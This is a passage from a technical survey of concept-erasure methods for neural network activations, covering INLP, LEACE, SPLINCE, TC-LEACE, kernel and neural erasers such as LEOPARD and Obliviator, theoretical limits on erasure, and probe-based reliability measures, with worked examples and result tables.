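Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method from 2020, trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects the activations onto the nullspace of the classifier's weights, and repeats until no new classifier can predict the concept. Each round removes the direction the classifier uses, which usually differs from the direction between the class means. In the four-point example, the best classifier uses x₁ − x₂. Projecting that out leaves the +1 points at (2, 2) and (0, 0) and the −1 points at (0, 0) and (−2, −2), so the class means still differ. The second round removes the remaining direction, which reduces every activation to zero.

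Something similar happens in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from the activations of BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of 768 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about the model. When applied to one layer at a time, INLP hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE hurt them most at layer 11. INLP's effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech because it removed so many dimensions.

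RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) trains an orthogonal projection to remove a concept while training a classifier to predict the concept from what remains, until neither improves. The researcher chooses the rank, so RLACE can make small edits, but the result depends on how well the optimization went. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, RLACE brought accuracy close to chance with a small edit. Only LEACE reached chance, and it was about a hundred times faster. Researchers have since tested INLP and RLACE inside a language model with independently trained probes, a harder test discussed later.

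### What an auditor can check

An affine edit consists entirely of P and b, so an auditor can check much of it without trusting the person who fitted it. The guarantee holds on the fitting data if P times the cross-covariance matrix is zero. The rank of I − P is the number of dimensions the edit changes. It should be 1 for a concept that is present or absent and at most 17 for 18 tags, and a higher rank means the edit removes more than erasure requires. If b preserves the mean, the mean squared change is the trace of (I − P)Σ(I − P)ᵀ, which is 4 in the example.

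The singular values of P are also worth checking because they show how much P can stretch an activation. In the example, P maps (0, 1) to (1, 1), lengthening it by a factor of √2, whereas an orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of some models, this stretching made the activations at certain layers grow until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending P with an orthogonal projection that also erases the concept, using just enough of it to keep the total variance from growing. Any blend of the two still erases the concept because both satisfy PC = 0.

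On new data, the auditor can compute the cross-covariance between the edited activations and the new labels. It won't be exactly zero, so the auditor can compare its size with what shuffled labels produce. A common substitute is to train a linear probe on the edited fitting data and check that it performs at chance. This shows almost nothing, because LEACE guarantees that result by construction, even if the edit fails on every other dataset.

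### Readers outside the guarantee

Nonlinear classifiers can often recover a concept after LEACE, because LEACE equalizes the class means but the distributions can still differ in other ways. The guarantee also has two gaps even for classifiers that most people would call linear.

First, the guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 on four activations with the concept, and −1, −1, −1 and 3 on four without it. Both means are 0, so the coordinate linearly guards the concept. Yet the rule "positive means present" classifies six of the eight activations correctly. A probe trained to the optimum with cross-entropy would ignore the coordinate, but a later unit that responds only to positive values could use it.

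The other gap appears when a classifier has more than two classes. Earlier work had argued that a language model's output layer can't recover a linearly erased concept because the layer is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that choosing among the layer's linear scores is a nonlinear step. For example, activations could form one cluster in each quadrant of the plane, with the concept present around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The activations with the concept and those without it both have mean zero. A softmax classifier with four outputs, whose weight vectors point into the four quadrants, can still identify each activation's quadrant with near certainty if its weights are large enough. A second linear classifier can then recover the concept from the first classifier's output alone.

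Ravfogel and colleagues proved that such a leak is impossible with two outputs. One thresholded linear classifier stacked on another is equivalent to a single one, so the pair can't predict the concept if no single classifier can. But the proof requires guardedness against classifiers that threshold their scores, and equal means don't guarantee that. In the eight-activation example, a binary classifier that outputs the sign of the coordinate identifies the concept 75 percent of the time.

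They tested both cases on BERT's representations of biographies, from which RLACE had removed gender. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked little about gender across 15 pairs of professions. For the multiclass case, they trained the intermediate labels adversarially to reveal as much about gender as possible, and 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover nearly all the information. This shows that a multiclass classifier can leak gender, but not that an ordinary classifier of professions would. A language model's output layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the existence of leaking classifiers is enough to refute the argument that the layer's linearity keeps an erased concept out of the output.

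### New data

The proof concerns the distribution on which the researcher fitted the eraser. With a finite sample, the estimated δ is slightly wrong, so the edit leaves part of the true difference in place. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a strong concept, the squared size of this remainder in whitened coordinates grows with d/n, the width divided by the number of examples, and hardly depends on the concept's strength. In the paper's experiments on photographs of faces, linear classifiers had an AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 on new images after LEACE. AUROC is the chance that a random example with the attribute ranks above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

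A shift in the data can do more damage, and fitting on more examples from the old distribution won't help. Suppose the class means in the worked example differ by (4, 1) on new inputs instead of (4, 0). The same matrix sends this difference to (1, 1), so the concept is linearly readable again.

Editing the activations at one layer also shifts their distribution at all later layers. To erase a concept throughout a model, Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the erasers in layer order, applying each one before fitting the next. They call this concept scrubbing.

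### Damage to correlated concepts

LEACE uses only the labels of the concept it erases, so if another property covaries with the same directions, erasing the concept also removes part of that property. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured this on biographies selected so that 90 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women were professors. When used to erase gender, LEACE kept 7 percent of the squared size of the covariance between the activations and being a professor, while SAL, an orthogonal projection that deletes the columns of C directly, kept 0.1 percent.

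Concept scrubbing shows how such damage can distort a conclusion about a model. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the loss of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that using SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance. But even with LEACE, the loss in three of the four Pythia models they tested was higher than the 2.66 bits per byte of a baseline that predicts tokens from their frequencies alone. Losing only part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that baseline, so some of the increase with LEACE probably also comes from other damage.

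Holsteg and colleagues propose SPLINCE as a remedy. It adds a second constraint to LEACE, that the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label y must stay the same:

P · Cov(h, z) = 0 and P · Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

SPLINCE uses the matrix that satisfies both constraints with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. A solution exists as long as the task and the concept share no direction of covariance with the activations.

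In the four-point example, suppose the task is to recognize the point (3, 1), so y is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The covariance of x with y is then (0.75, 0.25). SPLINCE must preserve this vector while deleting the first axis, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (3x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is 8, twice that of LEACE.

Deletion, LEACE and SPLINCE each leave only x₂ from the four points, copied or rescaled. A linear classifier trained afterwards can undo the rescaling, so it makes the same predictions in all three cases. Holsteg and colleagues prove this for all projections that delete the same directions, provided that the training has a unique optimum and no penalty on large weights. Preserving the task covariance can therefore matter only if the classifier or layer that reads the edited activations is regularized or frozen. The frozen case is the relevant one for interventions, because a language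 model's later layers are not retrained after the edit.

They tested SPLINCE at the last layer of Llama models on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", with the aim of removing gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". The figures show by how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds that Llama 2 7B continues with "he" instead of "she":

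| Edit | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three edits remove the effect of stereotypes (a value of 1 means no effect). SPLINCE also makes the model rely more on factual gender than it did before, and with edits at the last nine layers the factual figure rises to 78.17. A user who wants less stereotyping may not mind this, but it is a side effect by the standard of off-target selectivity. The model's behaviour can evidently change even when the covariance is kept fixed. On a test of which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE beat the other two edits in two of three Llama models, but its performance declined with the number of layers edited. The SPLINCE paper says it has no theory of when preserving the covariance helps.

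Another approach separates the concepts before erasing one of them. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the interference between two concepts as the share of one concept's recoverability that disappears when LEACE erases the other. They then train a transformation of the activations to reduce this interference. Applying the transformation before existing erasers raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 21.89 points on average, while leakage of the erased concept stayed about the same. An auditor has to check the trained transformation as well as the eraser.

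### Leakage within task groups

Some of the conflict between erasing a concept and keeping a task is unavoidable. Suppose a hospital shares activations computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so knowing the diagnosis helps a good deal in predicting whether the patient had a tube. The hospital wants the activations to reveal nothing more about the tube than the diagnosis does. As He and colleagues proved, linear guardedness over all patients can't achieve this for linear readers without destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis.

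Let y be the diagnosis and z the presence of a tube, both 0 or 1. Let q be the share of patients with the diagnosis, ρ_y the share with a tube in each diagnosis group, μ_y the mean activation in that group and c_y the covariance between activation and tube within it. Then

Cov(h, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

LEACE makes the left side zero. If tubes are more common in one diagnosis group and the edited activations still differ in mean between the groups, the last term is not zero. The within-group terms must cancel it, so c₀ or c₁ is not zero, and the activations keep some linear information about the tube within at least one diagnosis group. SPLINCE has the same problem because it preserves μ₁ − μ₀ by design.

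He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which sets c₀ and c₁ to zero and leaves the last term unchanged. It is ordinary LEACE applied to two concepts, the presence of a tube within each diagnosis group, and it removes at most two dimensions. By design, it does not guarantee guardedness over all patients.

They tested this on 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax was present in 3,196 and a chest tube in 1,423, of which 1,253 showed both. The activations came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays, and had 768 dimensions. They split the data by patient into five folds, fitted the erasers and the attackers on separate patients, and fixed their hypotheses before the main experiment. The attackers were logistic regression and an MLP, and in the conditional tests they also received the diagnosis. All figures are AUROC on new patients:

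| Test | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the activation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, better attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common audits here, even though the better attacker still scores 0.771 within the diagnosis groups. In the first audit, a linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the fitting data, scores exactly 0.5. In the second, an attacker who sees only the activation scores 0.804. This is below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the activations appear to add nothing.

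LEACE also lowers the linear pneumothorax probe's performance by 0.176, and TC-LEACE avoids about three quarters of this loss with nearly the same leakage. The loss occurs because guardedness forces every linear score to have the same average for patients with and without a tube. Patients with a tube usually have pneumothorax, so a score that detects it has to be higher for them on average. After LEACE, the linear probe had more difficulty detecting treated pneumothoraces than untreated ones.

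Most of the leakage within diagnosis groups is nonlinear, which neither eraser is guaranteed to prevent. Logistic regression reached only 0.606 after LEACE, and part of that was estimation error. To isolate the leakage implied by the theorem, He and colleagues refitted the erasers on the released activations themselves. Logistic regression then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, against 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The predicted leak is modest in this dataset, and the loss of accuracy on the diagnosis is the larger practical problem. The evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and only 34 patients in each test fold had images showing a tube without pneumothorax.

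They also tested a published method for medical images that subtracts the predictions of a regression on the protected attribute, as oracle LEACE does. Across three image models, the MLP scored 0.066 to 0.142 higher within diagnosis groups on the edited activations than on the unedited ones. This agrees with EleutherAI's warning and comes from finished image models and a realistic attribute.

The second dataset, CelebA, contains 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Across 85 pairs of attributes and four general image models, LEACE removed less than a tenth of the original leakage, and the better attacker still scored 0.860 to 0.900 within task groups. Most of these pairs are only weakly associated, so the theorem predicts little linear leakage for them, and logistic regression on the activations of one model, CLIP, averaged 0.579. TC-LEACE reduced the loss on the task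 mainly for strongly associated pairs. Over all pairs, its advantage did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues had set in advance.

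## Kernel and neural erasure of nonlinearly encoded concepts

LEACE has no effect at all on some concepts that a simple rule can read without error. One is the four-quadrant pattern that a multiclass classifier could exploit, reduced here to four equally likely points:

| Concept | Activation | Product x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 0 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

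Both groups already have the same mean, so LEACE returns every point unchanged, and the product of the coordinates still gives the concept exactly. As in exclusive-or, neither coordinate alone carries any information about the concept.

### Kernels

One remedy is to expand each activation x into a longer list of features Φ(x) in which the concept becomes linear. A kernel k(x, y) computes the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(y) directly from x and y, so an algorithm that needs only inner products never has to write the features out. In two dimensions, the degree-two polynomial kernel and its features are

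k(x, y) = (x·y + 1)²

Φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂, √2x₁, √2x₂, 1)

On the four points, the mean feature vector is (1, 1, √2, 0, 0, 1) when the concept is present and (1, 1, −√2, 0, 0, 1) when it is absent. The means now differ in the third feature, so a linear classifier can use that feature and a linear eraser can delete it. For activations of width 2,304, the same kernel has about 2.7 million features. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), has infinitely many.

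### Erasing in feature space

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, moved RLACE's contest between a projection and a classifier into feature space:

min_θ max_P Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ·PΦ(xₙ))

P deletes one direction of feature space, and the linear classifier θ predicts the label yₙ from what remains, with loss ℓ. Computing the exact objective takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so the method approximates each feature vector with 1,024 numbers.

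The solution is an edited feature vector, but a network's later layers read activations, and often no activation has the edited features. For example, deleting the third feature of the point (1, 1) leaves (1, 1, 0, √2, √2, 1). An activation with these features would need x₁² = x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0, which is impossible. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained an MLP f to find an activation that comes close, with the loss

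‖PΦ(x) − Φ(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ(f(x))‖²

The first term pulls the new activation's features towards the edited features, and the second penalizes any component that remains along the deleted direction. In the exclusive-or example, this loss is smallest when f moves (1, 1) to about (0.69, 0.69) and shrinks the other three points likewise. The product is then 0.48 or −0.48, and the concept can still be read from its sign, so mapping back to activations has undone the erasure.

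Even without that step, the concept would be recoverable, because the deletion leaves the features √2x₁ and √2x₂ intact and a reader can multiply them. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) make the general point in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against linear readers of that space.

The experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues agree with this. They used GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, and tried to erase whether a word leans male or female. Before the edit, classifiers with every kernel they tried, including the linear one, were over 99 percent accurate. The table gives accuracy in percent after the edit, where guessing would score about 50:

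| Kernel used to erase | Reader with the same kernel | Same type of kernel, other settings | MLP with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 49 | 97 |
| Linear | 54 | – | 97 |

A polynomial eraser largely stopped a polynomial reader with identical settings from recovering gender, but changing the reader's settings restored its accuracy to 98 percent. Mixtures of kernels did no better. The sigmoid reader scored 49 percent after every edit, including the linear one, so it is probably a weak reader. Ravfogel and colleagues had hypothesized that some kernel would capture gender completely, but they found none that did.

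The more expressive erasers gave no extra protection against readers outside their own kernel. Polynomial, Gaussian and MLP readers reached 98, 96 and 97 percent accuracy after linear erasure, the same as after polynomial and Gaussian erasure. Yet the score on a test of how strongly male and female names associate with science and art fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, and the vectors predicted human ratings of word similarity almost as well as before (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.40, against 0.40). An auditor who ran only these two popular tests would have seen a large drop in bias with almost no damage to the vectors, and would have missed that a small MLP could still read gender from nearly every word.

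### Matching distributions

Kernelized erasure computes the features first and then edits them. The opposite order gives a much stricter criterion: edit the activation to get z = g(x), then require the average of Φ(z) to be the same in both groups. The squared distance between the two averages is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = ‖E[Φ(z) | concept 1] − E[Φ(z) | concept 0]‖²

With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the edited activations have the same distribution in both groups, in which case no reader can tell the groups apart.

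Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, minimize the MMD over orthogonal projections. Their method, LEOPARD, sets g(x) = UUᵀx, where U has r columns and the researcher chooses r, the number of dimensions to keep. The training loss is

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²

where the first term keeps the columns of U at right angles and of length 1.

In the exclusive-or example with r = 1, the best projection keeps one coordinate and deletes the other. If it keeps x₁, that coordinate is 1 and −1 equally often in each group, so it is independent of the concept. An ordinary matrix can therefore completely erase a concept that LEACE leaves intact. A more expressive edit that only had to make the means equal, as LEACE does, would not need to change anything either.

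On real activations, LEOPARD has to delete most of the activation space. Saillenfest and Lemberger also found that it struggled to remove strong linear signals, so their better version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

They compared LEOPARD with two erasers that train an MLP, FaRM and KRaM. Both rely on a coding rate R(Z), roughly the number of bits needed to record the edited activations to a fixed precision, which grows as the activations spread out. FaRM spreads out activations that share a concept value, so that they stop clustering by concept. KRaM replaces the division into groups with a matrix K that gives more weight to pairs with similar labels, so it can also handle concepts that vary continuously. As *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) explains, spreading alone does not guarantee erasure, so KRaM also tries to keep the overall rate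 at its original value b. Enforcing exact equality got in the way of the erasure, which led to the relaxed objective that Pont and Garth write as

max R(Z|K) − λ|R(Z) − b|

The second term preserves the total spread of the activations, but it doesn't control which information accounts for that spread.

Saillenfest and Lemberger ran all three methods on BERT's representations of biographies, to erase gender, and on representations of tweets from another network, to erase a dialect label that the dataset uses as a proxy for race. The attackers were MLPs from a standard software library. The table shows accuracy in percent:

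| Method | Gender (chance 53.5) | Profession | Race (chance 50) | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| LEOPARD | 55.9 | 65.5 | 57.2 | 70.2 |

On the biographies, LEOPARD hides gender slightly better than the two neural erasers and keeps 10 to 14 points more of the profession. But it deletes 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions to do this, which removes a lot besides gender, although an auditor can see exactly which dimensions were deleted. On the tweets, the neural erasers do better on both measures. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limited expressiveness of a projection.

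The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. By description length, the labels were hardest to extract after FaRM, at 237 kilobits for gender in the biographies, compared with 192 after LEOPARD. Yet the probe was more accurate after FaRM than after LEOPARD.

### Obliviator and stronger attackers

Akbari and colleagues tested earlier methods with ten attackers and reported the result of the most successful one. The attackers were three training runs of an MLP with two hidden layers and seven support vector machine (SVM) classifiers with a Gaussian kernel at different settings. On biographies encoded by BERT, the most successful attacker still scored about 8 points above chance against the best earlier method. KRaM was among these earlier methods, and Saillenfest and Lemberger had measured only 3 points above chance for it. The two groups trained KRaM separately, so the attackers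 may not explain all of the difference.

Their own eraser, Obliviator, minimizes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which extends LEACE's cross-covariance condition from coordinates to features:

HSIC(Z, S) = ‖Cov(Φ(Z), Ψ(S))‖²

This is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of the edited activation Z and every feature of the concept S. It is 0 on the unedited exclusive-or points with linear kernels and 1/2 if Φ comes from the degree-two kernel. With Gaussian kernels, it is 0 only when Z and S are independent.

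Obliviator works in rounds. In each round, a small neural network with one hidden layer learns to minimize

HSIC(Z, S) − τ₁HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃HSIC(Z, Y)

where X is the original activation, Xᵢ is the input to the current round and Y is the label of a task worth preserving. The last term drops out if no task labels are available. A second step then picks the kernel functions of Z that covary most strongly with X, Xᵢ and Y among those that have zero covariance with S. Their values become the input to the next round.

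Obliviator brought all ten attackers close to chance on every dataset. The rounds appear to matter, since a single network trained with the same loss never achieved full erasure, whether it had one hidden layer or four. Akbari and colleagues say that they solve the problem numerically and that a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem.

Erasing a concept reduces task accuracy much more when the concept is correlated with the task. Akbari and colleagues built versions of the tweet data with different splits between the two dialects. In one, each sentiment was split evenly between the dialects, while in another, 80 percent of happy tweets were in one dialect and 80 percent of sad tweets were in the other. After Obliviator had reduced race accuracy to 55 percent, sentiment accuracy was 74.5 percent with the even split and 57.8 percent with the skewed one.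 Akbari and colleagues attribute the drop to a biased estimate of HSIC, but part of the loss is unavoidable on skewed data. If 80 percent of one group's tweets are happy and 20 percent of the other's, a classifier whose predictions are independent of the group must label the same share of tweets happy in both, so it will be wrong for at least 30 percent of tweets from the same distribution.

### The limit on what can survive

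How much can an edit keep if its output has to be fully independent of the concept? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit under some simplifying assumptions: there are finitely many possible activations, each occurs with only one concept value, and the edit sees only the activation X. Because X determines the concept A,

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

Independence makes the first term zero, and the second can't exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. So I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A) for any edit that fully erases the concept. More generally, an edit that keeps u bits about the activation leaks at least u − H(X|A) bits about the concept. The exclusive-or points have 2 bits of entropy, and the concept accounts for 1 of them. Keeping x₁ preserves the other bit, the most that any edit can preserve while erasing the concept.

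Giving every activation the same output erases the concept but also everything else, so the difficulty is keeping the other information. A deterministic edit can reach the limit on how much is kept only if the groups' activations have the same set of probabilities, in any order. The edit can then pair each activation in one group with an equally likely one in the other and give both the same output. In other cases, the paper's method maps each group's activations randomly to a common set of outputs, with probabilities chosen to preserve as much information as possible. Finding the best assignment is computationally hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of it.

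The paper also states that the limit is out of reach in these cases, which is too pessimistic if the edit can use more outputs than a group has activations. Suppose both concept values are equally common, and each has two possible activations:

| Concept | Activation | Probability within group | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | b | 1/2 | 2 or 3, with equal chance |
| 0 | c | 3/4 | 1 with chance 2/3, otherwise 2 |
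| 0 | d | 1/4 | 3 |

Both groups produce the outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the output is independent of the concept. Anyone who knows the concept can recover the activation from the output, so the edit keeps all 0.91 bits of H(X|A). No deterministic edit could keep any of this information while removing the concept, because the groups' output distributions would match only if every activation had the same output.

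Mutual information is also a poor measure of what a user would want to keep. For example, if the data are four equally likely biographies, of a male surgeon, a female surgeon, a male teacher and a female teacher, an edit could output 1 for the male surgeon and the female teacher, and 0 for the other two. The output is independent of gender and reaches the limit of 1 bit, but it is also independent of profession, so only a reader who already knows the gender can infer the profession from it.

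The guarantee requires knowing how often each activation occurs in each group. That is realistic for a fixed vocabulary of word vectors or for synthetic data, where the method achieved perfect erasure. A language model's activations depend on all the preceding text and rarely repeat exactly, so their frequencies can't be listed this way. For GloVe vectors and OpenAI text embeddings, the paper estimates the distributions from samples with kernel density estimation, so the guarantee holds only for the estimate. On these embeddings, the method leaked less than FaRM and KRaM and preserved about as much information, but leakage was measured with classifiers, as it is for every other method.

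### Reconstruction with the concept supplied

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim for the same limit without estimating the distributions. They train an encoder e that turns an activation x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder d that rebuilds x from the code and the concept value c:

loss = ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the concept separately, so it can reconstruct the activation well even if the code omits the concept. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code keeps H(X|C) bits, the most possible. The proof assumes that everything else about the activation is independent of the concept, and it doesn't show that training ever meets both conditions. The surgeon-and-teacher edit also meets them, so proving that the decoder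 correctly converts an activation from one concept value to another requires a further assumption that rules out such relabellings.

The codes stay useful in practice. On BERT representations of biographies, with gender accuracy around 56 percent, their method kept about 74 percent accuracy on profession, while Obliviator kept 56 percent, or 61 percent when it could use the profession labels. They report the best of five training runs for each method, so these figures probably overstate every method's performance somewhat. In simulations where the concept depended on one of three hidden factors, an MLP predicted the concept no better than chance, however strong the dependence was. The code gradually lost the factor tied to the concept but kept the other two.

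These results come from new classifiers trained on the codes. A language model's own later layers can't take a code of 512 numbers as input, nor can they use Obliviator's output, which is also in new coordinates. Simai and colleagues' decoder can turn codes back into activations. If it uses the same concept value for every activation, the result depends only on the code and so reveals no more about the concept than the code does. But when they replaced the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with decoded ones during text generation, the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable it is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. A code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more positions in the text, brought perplexity down to 10.9. LEOPARD's projection avoids the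 format problem because its output is still a vector in the original space, but the projection removes most of the dimensions, so the output may be just as unlike the activations the model normally processes.

### Proof, known distributions and failed attacks

LEACE's theorem covers every affine reader, and an auditor can check its condition by multiplying two matrices. A measured MMD supports a weaker statement about nonlinear readers. For any function f in the kernel's function space,

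|E[f(z) | concept 1] − E[f(z) | concept 0]| ≤ ‖f‖ · MMD

A small MMD therefore limits how much the average of a smooth function can differ between the groups. Functions that change abruptly have a large norm ‖f‖, so the bound barely constrains them. The auditor also estimates the MMD from a sample, so the true value may be larger.

If the edited activations are independent of the concept under a known distribution, no classifier or later layer of the model can extract information about the concept from them. An auditor can check this without training an attacker by computing the distribution of edited activations for each concept value and comparing these distributions. If the underlying distribution is an estimate, the auditor also has to check the estimate.

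Most claims of neural erasure are supported only by the failure of the particular attackers tested. An experiment by Akbari and colleagues shows that this evidence can mislead. After they applied a single deep encoder, their MLPs predicted the concept from the resulting codes no better than chance, while an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80 percent accuracy. When they reduced the dimensionality of the same codes, the MLPs matched the SVM. The original codes had contained the information, but the MLPs had failed to learn it. Akbari and colleagues therefore also check accuracy on the training data. If a flexible probe can't fit the examples it was trained on, the concept's classes probably overlap.

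Simai and colleagues tested independence directly. They computed HSIC on held-out tweets, shuffled the concept labels 500 times, and rejected independence if the real value was larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones. They repeated this on 20 separate subsamples of each size, so about one rejection in 20 would be normal for truly independent codes:

| Data | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
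|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled for mentions of other users | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With 1,000 tweets the codes pass the independence test, but with 5,000 they fail it at least half the time. The theorem's condition of independence therefore does not hold for the trained codes, even though their HSIC is at least 67 times lower than that of unedited BERT. On the first dataset, a nearest-neighbour classifier still predicted race with 57.3 percent accuracy, 7 points above chance, while a four-layer MLP reached only 52.9 percent. The remaining dependence may still be too weak to matter for many uses.

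Simai and colleagues also test an attacker who knows the edit. One of their baselines is an affine map that gives toxic activations the mean and covariance of non-toxic ones. New probes trained on the edited activations detected toxicity with 71.3 percent accuracy, about what the topic of the text alone allows. After the researchers applied the inverse of the map, new probes reached 84.9 percent. An invertible map preserves information, so the 13.6-point difference comes entirely from what the probes could learn.

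## Linear and nonlinear edits compared with independent probes

The attackers that test an eraser usually train on the edited activations, so they can learn to extract any information the edit left behind. A language model's later layers are frozen and can't adapt in this way. To find out what information the model uses, a researcher needs to know what a decoder trained only on unedited activations would detect in the edited ones. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this with validation probes, which are trained on unedited activations and are not used to build the edit.

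### The task and the data

Their first experiments used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model should prefer "locks" to "lock". The target property is the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), which alone determines the verb's form. The off-target property is the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). All edits act on the activation at the blank.

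The sentences come from Wikipedia. Canby and colleagues used 40 percent to train the validation probes, 40 percent to build the edits and the rest for testing. Among test sentences with such a noun, the noun is singular for about 86 percent of singular subjects and 71 percent of plural ones. A probe for the subject's number could therefore gain a little accuracy by using the noun's number, and its prediction for the subject would then change when an edit had altered only the noun. To prevent this, they dropped sentences from the validation probes' training data until the subject's number and the noun's number were statistically independent.

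### Completeness, off-target selectivity and reliability

Let P be a validation probe's predicted probabilities before the edit and P' its predictions after it. The total variation distance between two distributions is

δ(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If the edit is supposed to set the target to a new value z', then

completeness = 1 − δ(P'_target, all probability on z')

which is simply the probability that the probe now gives to z'. If the edit is supposed to remove a property with k values, the goal is a uniform distribution:

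completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · δ(P'_target, uniform)

For the other property, the probe's prediction should stay the same:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P'_other, P_other)/m

where m is the largest possible shift from P_other. This is off-target selectivity, not the control-task score of Hewitt and Liang. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, averaged over the test set:

reliability = 2CS/(C + S)

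An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero.

The goal of uniform probe predictions after an erasure is debatable. About 70 percent of the subjects are singular, and if a probe predicts that frequency, the edit's completeness is only 0.60. Under linear guardedness, the same prediction would count as a success. Canby and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a probe that never trained on erased activations to predict the frequencies. But it might, because its bias term comes from data with the same imbalance.

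### Edits that rewrite a property

Two of the six edits, INLP and RLACE, project out directions that reveal whether the subject is singular or plural. The other four are meant to switch it from one to the other.

AlterRep, introduced in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), starts from the classifiers that INLP trains. If w₁, …, w_r are their directions, scaled to length 1, and P_N is INLP's projection, the edit is

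h' = P_N h ± α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

with a plus sign for one value and a minus sign for the other. Suppose there is one classifier, which reads the first coordinate, and α is 1. INLP sends (2, 3) to (0, 3), while AlterRep can send it to (−2, 3), on the other side of the classifier's boundary. The absolute value makes AlterRep piecewise linear rather than linear, but all the directions come from linear classifiers.

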